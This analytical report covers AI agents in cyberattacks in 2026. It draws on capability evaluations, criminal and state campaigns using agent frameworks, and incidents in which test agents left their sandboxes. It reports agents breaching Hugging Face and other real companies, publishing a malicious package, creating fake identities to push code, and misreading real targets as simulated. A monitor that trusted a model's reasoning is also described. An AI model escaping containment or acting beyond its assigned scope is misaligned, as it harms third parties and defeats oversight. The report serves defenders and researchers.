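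GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra both took Irregular's and AISI's tests, and the apparent improvement from Sol to Astra depends heavily on the test. Astra roughly doubled Sol's success rate on CyScenarioBench and solved two and a half times as many FrontierCyber challenges. On Zero Energy, the completion rate rose from zero to 100%. The contrast may arise because completing a long chain requires every step to succeed, so small improvements at each step can greatly raise the completion rate. Zero Energy alone therefore doesn't show that the underlying skill rose as much as the completion rate. But an organisation whose network resembles the Zero Energy range would still face the full increase in completion rate.

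Irregular and AISI seem to disagree about hardened targets. Irregular concluded that GPT-6 Astra's abilities "did not extend to successful attacks against fully hardened targets". According to Thesis9, AISI thinks its results support OpenAI's rating of GPT-6.2 Astra as "Critical" for cybersecurity. OpenAI defines that level partly as the ability to devise and carry out new end-to-end attacks on hardened targets given only a high-level goal.

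Both findings can be true. FrontierCyber consists of separate challenges on particular products, whereas an attacker on a network can combine many products, accounts and settings. The attacker may find a route through the connections between products even if each product is secure. There is also no agreed threshold for "hardened", and Zero Energy lacked some protections that a strict definition would require.

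### The conditions of the Zero Energy test

AISI switched off the safeguards that normally make the models refuse or limit help with hacking. OpenAI reports that in its tests of jailbreaks, which are attempts to talk a model out of its restrictions, Astra refused 91.5% of requests and GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59%. A casual attacker would therefore have trouble repeating AISI's result with the public version. But safeguards limit who can use a capability without reducing the capability itself, and nobody can enforce them on an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run. A defender who takes capability as given should plan around the result without safeguards.

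A mistake in the range's router settings also helped the models. AISI had intended them to break into the outward-facing machines first, but the mistake let them reach protected internal services and the directory servers directly. They still had no credentials, but AISI treats their position as "assumed compromise", equivalent to that of an intruder who already has a foothold. The test is therefore good evidence of what the models can do once inside, but not of whether they could have got in from the internet. AISI plans to test the two starting points separately in the next version.

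The result is still relevant to real companies despite the mistake. The sales clerk's stolen password would give an intruder a foothold at Pellworth, and nobody has reviewed Pellworth's network as carefully as Zero Energy's. If experts can leave an unintended opening in a network built for a security test, a company of eighty people has probably left several in its own.

AISI turned off a group of Windows security features, including one that isolates stored credentials from the rest of the system, because they worked poorly in the simulation. The machines had only the security updates available before September 2026. An organisation that uses those features and installs updates promptly would have been a harder target, but it is unclear from Zorz's account whether the models would have failed against it.

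The network was also small and ran entirely on the company's own premises, with no cloud services, real users or forgotten old systems. This could make an attack easier or harder. A larger network takes longer to explore and contains more dead ends, but it has more accounts, software and mistakes to exploit. Real users can be tricked, and an intruder can hide in their traffic. The agents only had to recover one administrator's password data, and AISI did not measure whether they could keep their access for weeks or do serious damage.

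### A lower bound on what?

AISI calls its result "a floor, not a ceiling" for the models' ability in the test environment, which made many things easier for them. It expects that a better harness, a larger budget or a human directing the agent could improve the results further. The agents also had no internet access, which a real attacker's agent would have. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes how it had tightened its controls on internet access after agents in an earlier evaluation acted against real people.

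Changing only the harness can change how models rank. Constantin (2026), in *Booz Allen ranked 18 AI models on hacking*, reports that the consultancy and defence contractor Booz Allen tested 18 models on breaking into a live network and that only Claude Mythos finished. A cheap harness then closed the gap between Mythos and the others. Attackers can make the same improvement.

GPT-6.2 Astra can do at least what it did in Zero Energy, but it might still fail against a company that has the Windows protections missing from the range and a team watching the network. AISI's claim that its results are a floor is therefore consistent with its caveats about realism. A defender can reasonably treat the results as a minimum estimate of the attacker's skill, but needs other evidence to estimate the strength of the defence. The NCSC responded to the results by urging organisations to revisit their risk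 assessments.

### Ranges with a defender

Zero Energy had automated endpoint protection, but no person or AI system investigated alerts or responded to them. *ZERO-APT* (2026) criticizes earlier research for the same weakness, since attacking agents faced targets that never detected or countered anything. Detection matters particularly because agents' ability to hide seems to have grown much less than their ability to break in. In Irregular's short evasion tasks, GPT-6 Astra succeeded 52% of the time and GPT-5.6 Sol 51%, although GPT-6 Astra reached 100% in network attacks and in finding and exploiting flaws. If an operation required five independent evasions, each with a 52% chance of success, only about 4% of attempts would succeed at all five.

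That calculation assumes that the defender's monitoring tools work. If they don't, an agent can go unnoticed without any skill at evasion. AISI reports that when it used agents to search its own systems for weaknesses, a basic commercial alerting product flagged none of their activity as a security event.

Some researchers have begun adding a defending agent to the range. ZERO-APT has a model read the machines' activity logs and judge whether an intrusion is under way, at three levels of difficulty. At the weakest level, the defender has no detection rules and has to find the attack among records of normal activity. The middle level, meant to represent a routine corporate security team, adds four detection rules but also removes the normal activity from the logs. Real security teams do not get such clean logs, so detecting an attack at that level would be easier than in practice.

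The defender in *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* (2026) can also act on what it finds. It checks logs and network traffic at intervals. If it sees repeated failed logins or an unauthorised program, it can block connections, stop programs, replace credentials, isolate machines or set up decoys. It knows the layout of the network and holds administrative credentials, while the attacker has to discover everything. On one platform it started 30 minutes before the attacker, so it could strengthen the network first. A well-organised company would also have most of these considerable advantages.

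The available results are mixed. Researchers ran 20 experiments with AI attackers and AI defenders on two simulated networks, one modelled on a business and one on military infrastructure. The attackers took over between 2 and 12 machines in all ten experiments on the business network, but in all ten on the military network the defenders either held them off or fought them to a stalemate. This pattern held whichever of two models ran the defence and whichever known hacking group the attacker imitated.

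The network therefore seems to have mattered more than the defending model. But the experiments compared only two networks, which may have differed in many ways, so they do not show which features protected the military one. In eight of the ten experiments on the business network, the attackers took over the defender's own tool for managing machines and used it to control the network. A tool that can isolate any machine in an emergency has authority over all of them, so an intruder who captures it gains that authority too.

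## Attacks run by agents in 2026

Attackers were already using agents against real organisations while AISI was testing models on simulated ones. *APT Activity Roundup 2026*, from Trend Micro's business security division, TrendAI, records one case in the first half of 2026 in which an agent did its own reconnaissance and lateral movement. By late November, authorities in the United States, Britain, Switzerland and Italy had published warnings. The division of work between people and software varied widely among these attacks, even excluding cases in which agents broke into systems by accident.

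### Thousands of credentials in under six hours

On 8 September, Google Threat Intelligence Group described an operation from the second quarter of the year. According to SiliconANGLE's *Google says attackers used AI agents to steal credentials* (2026), the attacker was probably a criminal after money and first broke into an organisation's cloud systems. The attacker then used an AI coding chatbot, a prompt and written instructions to assemble a team of agents. The agents scanned for weaknesses and collected credentials. They fixed errors and kept changing the internet addresses they worked from, all without an operator. Because they ran inside the first victim's cloud, their traffic appeared to come from a legitimate business.

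The operation compromised thousands of credentials belonging to other organisations. ITPro's *We can assume that all threat actors are using AI* reports that planning, building and running it took under six hours. The article's opening sentence says agents also broke into the cloud, but its fuller account, like SiliconANGLE's, says the attacker got in first and then deployed the agents. The six hours therefore probably exclude the initial break-in.

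CyberInsider reports that GTIG thought the operation mattered because of its speed and independence, as the techniques were familiar. GTIG added that it had not yet seen attackers use a fully autonomous system to discover zero-day flaws and exploit them in real targets.

### From patch to exploit without a person

GTIG's next quarterly report, published on 16 November, described something closer to that. Riley (2026), in *Google says an AI framework turned security patches into exploits*, explains that GTIG found a system it calls exploit_agent on a server the operator had left exposed to the internet. When a software maker publishes a fix, comparing the old and new code reveals where the flaw was. exploit_agent continuously compared versions of popular web applications, worked out the likely flaw, drafted an exploit and ran it automatically. It therefore relied on websites whose owners had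 not yet installed the fix, such as Pellworth's web shop.

A person still had to set up the system and supply the keys for the language models it used. The configuration file contained an instruction in Russian to enter them "right here, not in the chat". The victim data suggests that the targets were French websites in media, entertainment and education.

It is less clear how much of the rest exploit_agent did. *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack* (Otto, 2026) describes an attack with no human involved at any stage, but in the sentence it quotes, Google claims full automation only of "vulnerability discovery and exploitation". The server also held scripts for exploring a victim's network, guessing passwords and installing webshells, which are small programs that let an intruder control a web server remotely. One script removed webshells left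 by rival attackers. The stolen data proves that the operator got into real systems, but some of it may have come from guessed passwords rather than exploits the system wrote.

exploit_agent also differs from what GTIG had said in September that it had not seen, at least as CyberInsider words it. A system that starts from a published fix does not discover an unknown flaw, because somebody else has already found it. Riley reports that GTIG thinks attackers may find this more efficient than hunting for zero-days.

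Such attacks can begin within days of a disclosure. After two flaws in PaperCut's print-management servers became public, security researchers used language models to write working exploits within a day. Four days after the disclosure, the monitoring company GreyNoise was tracking a campaign that went on to hit hundreds of organisations, probably with exploits written by language models. In one case, the intruder became an administrator of the victim's directory within minutes of breaking in.

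### ARTEX

Many attackers did not have to build a system. Penetration testers have ready-made harnesses for running agents, and an attacker can use the same software against anyone. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *ARTEX and Friends* (2026) calls such harnesses "agentic offensive frameworks".

ARTEX has drawn the most official attention. According to the FBI's *Threat Overview of ARTEX Autonomous Penetration Testing Framework* (2026), the user states a goal in ordinary language, and specialised agents turn it into commands and carry them out. ARTEX has no model of its own, so the user connects it to one from an outside supplier. Its developer released it in July, saying it was for authorised tests, and withdrew it on 8 October after reports of abuse.

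By then it was too late to recall ARTEX. ThreatRoundup's *FBI* (2026) cites a count of 8,427 ARTEX control consoles visible on the internet between June and late November, of which 7,596 first appeared after the withdrawal. Some belong to researchers and legitimate testers, so the count is a poor measure of attacks, but it shows that copies kept spreading.

The best-known victims are South Korean financial institutions. The Korea Times' *Chinese-speaking hacker possibly linked to AI-driven attacks on S. Korean banks* (2026) reports that a single hacker used ARTEX to breach several of them between late September and early October. The FBI says the attacks exposed the personal information of about 67,000 people. It also reports that some ARTEX intrusions, in Korea or elsewhere, went from initial targeting to privileged access in less than three hours.

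Espionage groups use ARTEX too. CrowdStrike's *VAPOR PANDA Uses AI-Driven ARTEX to Grow Global Espionage Campaign* (2026) describes a group that combined it with DeepSeek (a Chinese family of models) and another commercial model to attack several high-value targets. Greig's *FBI flash alert says Artex tool automating cyberattacks at ‘machine speed’* (2026) adds that Microsoft blamed Chinese state-backed hackers using ARTEX for an attack on ConnectWise, which makes software for managing other companies' computers.

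The scale of the ConnectWise attack is uncertain. The FBI said in its 13 November alert that the attack "enabled access to" more than 2,250 customers' systems. The version of the alert published six days later in Hays Post's *FBI warning* (2026) mentions only attempted sign-ins. Some of these attempts may have failed, so the figure is safer to read as a count of targets than of victims.

The agents mostly got in through ordinary weaknesses. The FBI lists administrator passwords left in the code of web pages, interfaces that required no login, weak passwords and leaked credentials for remote access, and flaws in web applications. The agents did particularly well against systems that get little attention from security staff, such as supplier portals, staff applications and old services nobody has retired. In at least one intrusion, endpoint protection blocked their attempts to move to the directory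 servers.

### Other frameworks and the people behind them

Frameworks carry out widely varying shares of an attack, even among attacks on a single country. TrendAI examined three servers that attackers had used against organisations in Japan, and *CyberStrikeAI Uses 44 AI Agents to Automate Hacking Operations Against Japan Targets* (The Hacker News, 2026) summarises the findings.

On one server, a framework called CyberStrikeAI divided the work among 44 agents. They handled every step from reconnaissance to data theft and wrote a report on each target in the same format. Over a short period in October, they tested weaknesses at 19 or more organisations, at least 16 of them in Japan. TrendAI calls this "validation activity", so these organisations were not necessarily breached.

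A person led the 24-day campaign on another of the servers in August and September, using a language model to speed up planning and tool-writing. In one intrusion, the attacker got into a mapping server that still had its default credentials, and took land records, email data and Windows credentials. The remaining server belonged to an experienced operator who ran at least six campaigns between January and October and used AI only to write tools and scripts. TrendAI found no evidence that any two of the cases shared an operator.

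Other attackers use frameworks for particular steps. Riley reports that one used CAIRN, which also runs several agents together, during an intrusion in the American aerospace sector. Another used a customised platform built on PentAGI to scan organisations across Asia for weaknesses from late August to early October.

An attack on Taiwan's government in July seems to have needed little human help. Tenable's *The Agentic AI threat cluster* reports that the country's Ministry of Digital Affairs confirmed a "near-autonomous" operation. Agents mapped 21 connected government systems, compromised 85 accounts and took more than 2,564 personnel records in about four days. Tenable traces this attack and six other incidents to weaknesses in how systems identify users and check their logins.

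CybersecAsia describes an attacker whose agent searched for vulnerable copies of n8n, a program for automating office work. The agent found more than 25,000 installations in China reachable over the internet, but all of them required a login, and the attempt compromised none. The same attacker stole data from three organisations by exploiting a different flaw by hand.

The FBI returned to the subject on 5 December in *Cyber Actors Use Super Intelligence to Automate Attacks Against US Government* (2026), using "super intelligence" to mean AI. The bureau now treats ARTEX as one example of a broader shift towards largely automated attacks. But ThreatRoundup, summarising press coverage of the announcement, notes that people still choose the targets and supervise the agents.

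### What Switzerland, Italy and Britain reported

Switzerland's National Cyber Security Centre confirmed the country's first five attacks by AI agents in late November. The Hacker News' *Switzerland Confirms AI-Assisted Cyberattacks Breached Critical Infrastructure Operators* (2026) reports that four succeeded. Three of the five targeted operators of critical infrastructure, and two of those succeeded without causing major disruption. The other victims included small and medium-sized companies. The victims have not been named, and the attackers are unknown. The agency gave ARTEX and CyberStrikeAI as examples of available tools, but did not say the attackers used either.

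Four successes in five attacks can't be read as the agents' success rate, because the victims came forward voluntarily, and a company is more likely to notice and report an agent that got in than one that failed a few hundred times and left. The count is also slightly uncertain, since an advisory published two days earlier said that the agents had succeeded in every case known at the time.

The Swiss agency says the agents often scan for known weaknesses that the owner has not fixed, attack many targets in parallel, and switch to another method when a defence responds. This switching leaves a company much less time to react. The agency also found that the number of AI attack tools freely available online had nearly doubled since October.

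Italy's national incident response team, CSIRT Italia, issued a bulletin the same week about mass compromise campaigns. In the cases it observed directly, agents broke into a large number of systems within a few hours. They adapted within seconds and combined software flaws, configuration mistakes and stolen credentials. The published summary doesn't give the number of systems, but even a few dozen in an afternoon would be hard for a small group of people to match by hand.

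Britain's NCSC has the longest record of the three, going back to September. Martin (2026) reports in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* that organisations in several sectors had suffered incidents involving these frameworks. Some attacks knocked internet-facing services offline, while others gave attackers a foothold from which agents could continue. The NCSC found that the causes were credentials left in stored source code, badly configured cloud systems, and services with default passwords or no login. It concluded that "none of the weaknesses being exploited are new or novel" and that good basic security could have prevented nearly everything it had seen.

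The NCSC also said that the tools the agents use offer nothing a typical attacker could not already get, but that the frameworks provide "an uplift in capability". Both can be true because a scanner or a password-guessing program does the same thing whether a person or an agent runs it, but the agent uses it faster, tries every option and learns immediately from each failure.

### Cheap, exhaustive and noisy

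Such ordinary weaknesses are now so dangerous partly because agents can retry with little effort and search exhaustively. The FBI reports that agents catalogued over 110,000 entries in a victim's directory during one or more ARTEX intrusions. A person would rarely read that many entries to find one misconfigured account. The bureau's December announcement adds that agents quickly modify requests that fail and use any credentials they discover. They also chain together several minor misconfigurations to gain administrative control, so a fault that looks harmless in isolation may complete a path to that control.

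The NCSC attributes the low cost to free frameworks combined with either cheap open models or access to commercial models bought from illegal resellers. Some attackers pay almost nothing. Greig cites an Amazon investigation of groups that used ARTEX to steal credentials for AI services, then used the stolen keys to run the agents that searched for more. The cost-per-success formula assumes that the attacker pays for each attempt, but in an operation like this one, much of the cost is charged to other people's accounts.

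The speed and persistence of these attacks leave traces. The NCSC calls the activity noisy and easy to detect, though it warns that future frameworks may be designed to hide it more. CSIRT Italia found that each action taken separately looks like normal traffic. Both can be right, because thousands of login attempts in a few minutes, in an unusual order, stand out even if each attempt looks normal. A defender who judges every request separately may therefore miss an attack that would be obvious from the whole sequence. Detection also helps only if someone responds in time, and the FBI warns that agents can reach their objective before defenders have coordinated a response.

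### Noisy attacks are the ones that get found

Nobody has a random sample of attacks. Investigators learned about exploit_agent and the three Japanese operations because the attackers had left their servers exposed. The Swiss cases came from victims who noticed something and chose to report it. Both routes are more likely to reveal careless or conspicuous attackers.

Investigators could greatly overestimate the share of attacks by agents that are noisy. Suppose that attackers ran 100 noisy operations and 100 quiet ones, and that investigators discovered half of the noisy ones but only 5% of the quiet ones. They would know of 50 noisy operations and 5 quiet ones, and would conclude that about 91% of attacks by agents are noisy when the true share is half. These detection rates are invented, but investigators would err in the same direction whenever they discovered a much larger share of noisy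 operations than of quiet ones.

The way investigators identify agents also biases the evidence. The FBI lists fast decisions and rapid changes after a failed request among the signs of an agent. An agent told to work slowly would show fewer of these signs, and investigators might attribute the intrusion to a person. The evidence that agents are noisy is therefore partly circular, because noise is one of the signs investigators use to identify them.

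The incidents alone cannot establish how often agents carry out attacks unnoticed. GPT-6 Astra's modest results in Irregular's evasion tests are independent evidence that hiding is harder for agents than breaking in, at least for now.

### Familiar attacks, or a new kind?

Officials and companies disagree about how much has changed. TrendAI thinks that AI has enlarged the attackers' workforce but that "the work still consists of looking for unlocked doors". The NCSC broadly agrees. But GTIG considers its November findings a critical inflection point, and Free Press Journal quoted Google's boldest phrase in its headline, *Google Says 'Era Of Autonomous Attacks Has Arrived'*.

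The weaknesses involved in these attacks strongly support TrendAI's view. The human-led campaign in Japan got in through default credentials, and the NCSC found agents exploiting the same mistake in Britain. An ordinary login requirement stopped the agent that found 25,000 copies of n8n. If agents were succeeding by methods that only they could use, the authorities' lists of causes should include something unfamiliar, and so far they do not. The selection effect weakens this argument somewhat, because an attack through an unknown flaw is harder to discover and explain.

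GTIG's case depends on an agent doing work that used to take a skilled person, which is turning a patch into a working exploit. If exploit_agent does this continuously and unattended, the shortage of attackers that Irregular described no longer protects a company like Pellworth, even though the flaw in its web shop is ordinary.

Still, one server is weak evidence of a new era. Many hurried exploits also fail. After the makers of PHP, a language that many websites run on, fixed two flaws on 21 October, hundreds of supposed exploits appeared within days, and Otto reports that most were probably written by AI and did not work. Otto also cites Google's count of 22 exploited zero-days in August, compared with 11 per month earlier in the year and an average of eight per month in 2025. The rise is striking, but the count does not show whether people or models found the flaws.

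The clearest sign of a change in kind would be an agent that finds an unknown flaw and uses it against a real victim with nobody directing it. In May, Google reported a case that meets part of this description, although a person was still planning the operation. *Read our new report on AI-powered threats and our latest defenses* describes the first zero-day exploit that Google believes an attacker developed with AI. The attacker planned to use it widely, and Google thinks its discovery of the exploit may have prevented that.

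The evidence therefore supports greater speed and scale in nearly every known attack, and a real change in who exploits flaws that vendors have already fixed. It does not yet establish that attackers are using agents to find unknown flaws unattended. The reason may have more to do with economics than with ability. The FBI found that attackers running ARTEX mostly use DeepSeek's Flash models, which are cheap and rarely refuse requests framed as security testing. Attackers have had little need for the considerably stronger models that solved Zero Energy while default passwords keep working, so the incidents of 2026 are a poor guide to what a determined attacker could do with the best model available.

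## Agents that left their assigned task

A person intended every attack described so far. In 2026, AI agents also broke into organisations that nobody had meant to attack, mostly while developers were testing how well the agents could hack.

Suppose a testing firm invents a company called Pellworth Supply, builds a small network for it, and tells an agent to find a secret file there. A fault in the exercise makes the file unreachable, and the test machine has an internet connection that the firm thinks it has blocked. The agent searches online, finds the web shop of a real company called Pellworth Supplies, mistakes it for part of the exercise, and breaks in through an unfixed flaw. The intrusion required the agent to have a goal, meet an obstacle, find a route outside its assignment, and be able to follow that route. The real company could have prevented only the last of these, by fixing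 its web shop. In *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges*, Schneier (2026) calls the agent's behavior in such cases "genie behavior", presumably after the genie who grants a wish exactly as worded.

### OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face

The largest case began with ExploitGym, a benchmark of 898 tasks in which an agent has to exploit a piece of software to retrieve a hidden flag. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that there were 198 tasks none of the company's models had ever solved, and that some may have no known solution. In July the agents were working on them in sandboxes (isolated virtual computers), without permission to use the internet or contact one another. To measure what the models could do, OpenAI had reduced their safeguards.

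The agents got out of the sandboxes, which OpenAI had tested and assumed would hold, and gained access to the internet and to a place where they could leave each other messages. Agents stuck on their tasks then searched other companies' services for answers. They ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers, took full control of one, and obtained some private data and credentials for the company's messaging platform. Other agents, running GPT-5.6 Sol, copied private evaluation data into a public dataset.

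The agents exploited previously unknown flaws in Hugging Face's systems without human direction. No attacker is known to have done this with an agent, so the clearest example so far is an accident. The exploit was also unnecessary for most of the agents, which already had the right flag. They had read that the benchmark also checked how an agent found the flag, but OpenAI's version did not.

Hugging Face announced the intrusion before OpenAI knew it was involved. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reports that Hugging Face had recognised the work of an autonomous agent system but could not tell which model powered it. Three days after the announcement, on 19 July, a security alert at OpenAI flagged unusual activity involving the company's own credentials, and staff linked it to the intrusion the next day. An internal team had seen agents leaving messages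 and reaching the internet in late May, but the people who handled a related outage in early July did not understand the significance. OpenAI already monitored the written reasoning of many of its models, though not in these tests. It later found that the current version of this monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents entered Hugging Face.

### Sealed tests that were not sealed

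Anthropic searched 141,006 of its own test runs in response to OpenAI's disclosure. On 30 July, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) described three intrusions. Anthropic (2026) added a fourth in September, after finding runs that the first search had missed. All four happened in capture the flag exercises built by Irregular. The models were told in their prompts that they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. The prompts set no limits on where to look for the flag.

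| Model | Obstacle | What it treated as part of the exercise | Effect on outsiders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early Claude Opus 4.6 | It had accidentally cut off its own target | A third party's machine | Gained administrator access, changed settings and read one person's information |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | It could not find the flag | A real company with nearly the same name as the fictional one | Downloaded user records and deleted an account |
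| Claude Mythos 5 | It needed the target to install its code | The public repository for Python software | Published a malicious package that 15 outside systems installed, then entered a security company's database |
| Internal research model | Its target shut down after 24 hours | Neighbouring machines on the internet | Broke into an unrelated company's systems, downloaded files and installed a remote-control script |

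The repository's security systems removed the malicious package within about an hour. When Anthropic published its July account, it had reached two of the three affected organisations, and neither had detected anything. The Opus 4.6 intrusion happened in January, and Anthropic discovered it about seven months later.

Irregular's tests were also involved in other developers' cases. Meta confirmed on 5 August that one of its models had exploited a flaw in another company's systems, after a misconfiguration at Irregular gave the model internet access. Mann reports in *A Meta AI Model Hacked Another Company During Cybersecurity Testing* that the model, Muse Spark 1.1, changed the other company's internal systems. Meta declined to give NPR (2026) more detail about what the model did, and it has published much less than OpenAI or Anthropic.

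Google's Gemini models entered three companies' systems in May, during another capture the flag exercise. Simon Willison (2026) quotes the Wall Street Journal's report that the model guessed passwords in one case and used credentials from a public repository in the other two. Google said the model stopped each time once it determined that the company was real. Kerns (2026), in *Gemini hacked multiple companies in cybersecurity test gone awry*, adds that the model reportedly retrieved no information. Google knew about the intrusions in July but disclosed them only in September, when the newspaper asked. OpenAI also had a case at Irregular, in which an invented target's name matched a real website.

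One supplier built all these tests, so they provide little evidence about how often other testers make the same mistake. They provide better evidence that the behaviour occurs in more than one developer's models.

### A test with the internet left on

AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes 122 runs in which seven models attempted two cyber ranges. AISI had connected the agents to the internet so that they could download tools, and had switched off the developers' misuse filters. It had not anticipated that the agents would use the connection to act against real people, and had not forbidden it.

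In 10 of the runs, agents took 19 out-of-scope actions, meaning actions outside the systems or task assigned to them. Mythos 5 took 17 of these, in 9 of its 43 runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol took two, in one of its 35 runs. Most of the actions were part of one sustained effort, in which an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and created fake identities to vouch for it. A human maintainer refused the code, and a member of the public who suspected it was malicious opened it only in an isolated environment. AISI found no resulting harm, but it warns that in several cases harm was narrowly avoided and that this depended on people being alert.

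AISI's general security monitoring flagged unusual data leaving a test machine on 28 July, three days after the activity began. Staff stopped every run within an hour of the alert.

Anthropic's first search found intrusions in six of 141,006 runs, or about one in 23,500, whereas agents went out of scope in about one in 12 of AISI's runs. The gap is partly due to AISI counting unsuccessful attempts. But every AISI agent also had a hard task and an open connection, and Anthropic's agents probably seldom had both. A low overall rate is therefore weak reassurance about how an agent will behave when it gets stuck on a task and has an open connection.

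### Outside hacking tests

Anthropic thinks such behaviour is unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody has told the model to carry out a cyberattack. Later disclosures make this view less reassuring. Coker (2026) reports in *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* that in June an OpenAI agent got into the portal for Australia's public health insurance statistics and accessed non-public files. The agent's task was health research, according to Health Tech World's *OpenAI agent hacks government health portal* (2026).

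Anthropic's agents also submitted 20 visa applications through the US State Department's website. *Anthropic AI Agent Filed Real Visa Forms on US Gov Site* (Cross, 2026) reports that practice environments had failed to load. Much as in the break-ins, the agents met an obstacle and continued on a real system, although filling in a public form is not a break-in. *Anthropic Revises AI Evaluations After Visa Applications, False Homicide Tip* (EconoTimes, 2026) dates 19 of the applications to August, after Anthropic had disclosed its first three intrusions.

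These agents were apparently still in training or testing, and the versions that customers use have more protection. OpenAI found that running its models with ChatGPT's harness and standard instructions could reduce their tendency to compromise infrastructure during ExploitGym more than a hundredfold. However, an outsider cannot tell which version they will encounter.

### Why the agents kept going

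Anthropic at first blamed mainly the test environment. In July it called its incidents closer to an operational failure than a failure of alignment (the match between a model's behaviour and what its developers intend). On this view, testers should check every path to the internet beforehand, watch the runs live and tell the agent which systems are in scope. Anthropic still believes that proper isolation would have prevented all four incidents. But AISI's connection was deliberate, and OpenAI's agents got past a boundary that the company had tested, so careful configuration would not have been enough in every case.

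OpenAI puts more weight on persistence. The 198 tasks that its models had never solved made up 22% of ExploitGym but 93% of the tasks the agents discussed in their messages. An unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up as any other. This may be partly because agents on unsolved tasks ran longer and had more time to find the messages. If persistence is the cause, developers should remove broken tasks and give agents an acceptable way to stop.

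Anthropic tested that remedy by replaying part of the research model's run with an added instruction that the model could end a broken task without penalty. In every replay, the model gave up within four turns of finding its target gone. The early Opus 4.6 had tried to give up eight times during the real incident, but the command for doing so did not work. AISI's evidence is less favourable because, although faulty prompts had led some of its agents to think that no permitted solution existed, agents also went out of scope in runs where they had the instructions they needed.

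By September Anthropic had changed its diagnosis and thought that its models had been reckless and had discounted signs that their surroundings were real. When researchers showed each result from Mythos 5's run on its own to a separate copy of the model, the copies judged 79% of the results to be signs of a real system. During the run, the model had clearly said so about only 1%.

Stronger evidence that the target was real affected Mythos 5's written reasoning more than its actions. In replays from one decision point, adding such evidence raised the share in which the model wrote that the target might be real from about 11% to 88%, but it still went ahead about 45% of the time. Only an explicit statement that the machine was live on the public internet reliably stopped it from uploading the package by its original route. Isolating a test does not correct this fault, so developers would have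 to change how they train the model. They would also need monitors that do not rely on the model's account of its situation. One of Anthropic's new monitors would have missed the Mythos 5 intrusion because it accepted the model's reasoning that everything was simulated.

Opus 4.7 made a different mistake. It recognised that the company was real but assumed it had permission to attack. In replays, further proof that the company was real made almost no difference. A notice on the company's system forbidding access reduced the share of replays with any action against the company from 69% to 23%, and most of the remaining actions only read information. An order from the operator stopped all such actions.

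A company could put up such a notice for almost nothing, but it works only if the agent follows it. Even direct reminders become less effective after a few turns. Mythos 5, whose actual run lasted nearly 1,900 actions, stopped in 90% of replays when it had just received a reminder of its scope, but in only 40% when the reminder was three turns old.

These explanations are compatible. The research model misread the evidence, but it would have done no harm if its target had stayed up or the connection had been closed.

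### What the victim can rely on

Almost every remedy above has to be applied by a developer or a tester. Pellworth cannot inspect a testing firm's network or retrain somebody else's model, and it may hear about a mistake months later. *Australian prime minister says it took 'way too long'* (Kobie, 2026) describes officials' anger at how long OpenAI took to disclose the Medicare intrusion. *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026) reports that in October the American government introduced a requirement to report such incidents. This should shorten the delay, but reports will still come after the intrusion.

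Knowing an agent's intent does little to help the victim during an intrusion. Hugging Face could see an agent taking credentials and moving between its machines, and had to contain it whatever its purpose. Largely the same protections also apply to agents that left their task and agents used by attackers. In its July account, Anthropic says its models got in by basic techniques, such as exploiting weak passwords and interfaces that required no login. Attackers' agents used the same weaknesses all year. Hugging Face is the exception, because fixing known flaws would not have removed the unknown ones that the agents found there.

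Counting on an agent to realise its mistake and leave would also be unwise. Anthropic's research model stopped after recognising a real company, which initially encouraged Anthropic. But when Anthropic replayed the run from that moment, the model backed off within ten actions only 5.5% of the time. Gemini stopped in all three of Google's cases, but a model that stops only 37% of the time would stop in three out of three cases about once in twenty times.

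The same misunderstanding can lead a more capable agent to do more damage. The Office of Senator Blunt Rochester (2026) warned Meta in a letter that a future model could use the same gaps in testing to compromise critical infrastructure. More capable models might also behave better. In Anthropic's simulation of the Mythos 5 incident, that model took severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and two newer models did so about 30% of the time.

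The chain formula gives a rough idea of whether that improvement is enough. Suppose a fault in testing points an agent at real companies 1,000 times, and serious damage takes 32 steps. An agent that goes ahead 80% of the time and succeeds at 90% of steps would cause serious damage about 27 times. One that goes ahead only 30% of the time but succeeds at 99% of steps would cause it about 217 times. The step rates are invented and the 30% comes from a simulation, but behaviour has to improve very quickly to offset capability gains that multiply at every step.

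## Why an organisation cannot set the capability it faces

Pellworth can choose its suppliers, software and passwords, but not the model an intruder uses. Several premises support this claim, some with much better evidence than others. The claim would still hold if one or two of them were false, because an attacker needs only one way to get a capable model.

### Attackers choose their own models

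An attacker can change models without anyone's permission. Someone who runs ARTEX with a cheap model today can connect it to a better one next month and keep everything else the same. In May 2025, the NCSC judged it almost certain that most groups would use or adapt commercial and openly available models, and the attacks of 2026 fit that forecast.

Attackers don't always choose the best model, and most of those running ARTEX have not. If Pellworth stops default passwords from working, many attackers will probably move on, but one who particularly wants Pellworth's data then has a reason to pay for a stronger model.

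### How far open-weight models trail

The companies that make the strongest models keep the parameters private, so they can monitor users and cut them off. Nobody can do this with an open-weight model after its release. Supervision can therefore keep a given level of ability from attackers at most until open-weight models reach it.

AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026, estimated the delay. AISI tested open-weight models, found the closed models that performed about equally well, and counted the months between their release dates. The tests consisted of AISI's cyber ranges and 70 short tasks, with five attempts at each task. The last row of the table comes from a later test.

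| Open-weight model | Test | Closed model used for comparison | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | Short tasks | Equal to Claude Opus 4.6 | 4 months |
| GLM-5.2 | The Last Ones | Equal to Claude Opus 4.5 | just under 7 months |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | Short tasks | Equal to Claude Opus 4.5 | 5 months |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | The Last Ones | Worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5 | more than 7 months |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Newer ranges | Similar to Claude Mythos 5 | 4 months |

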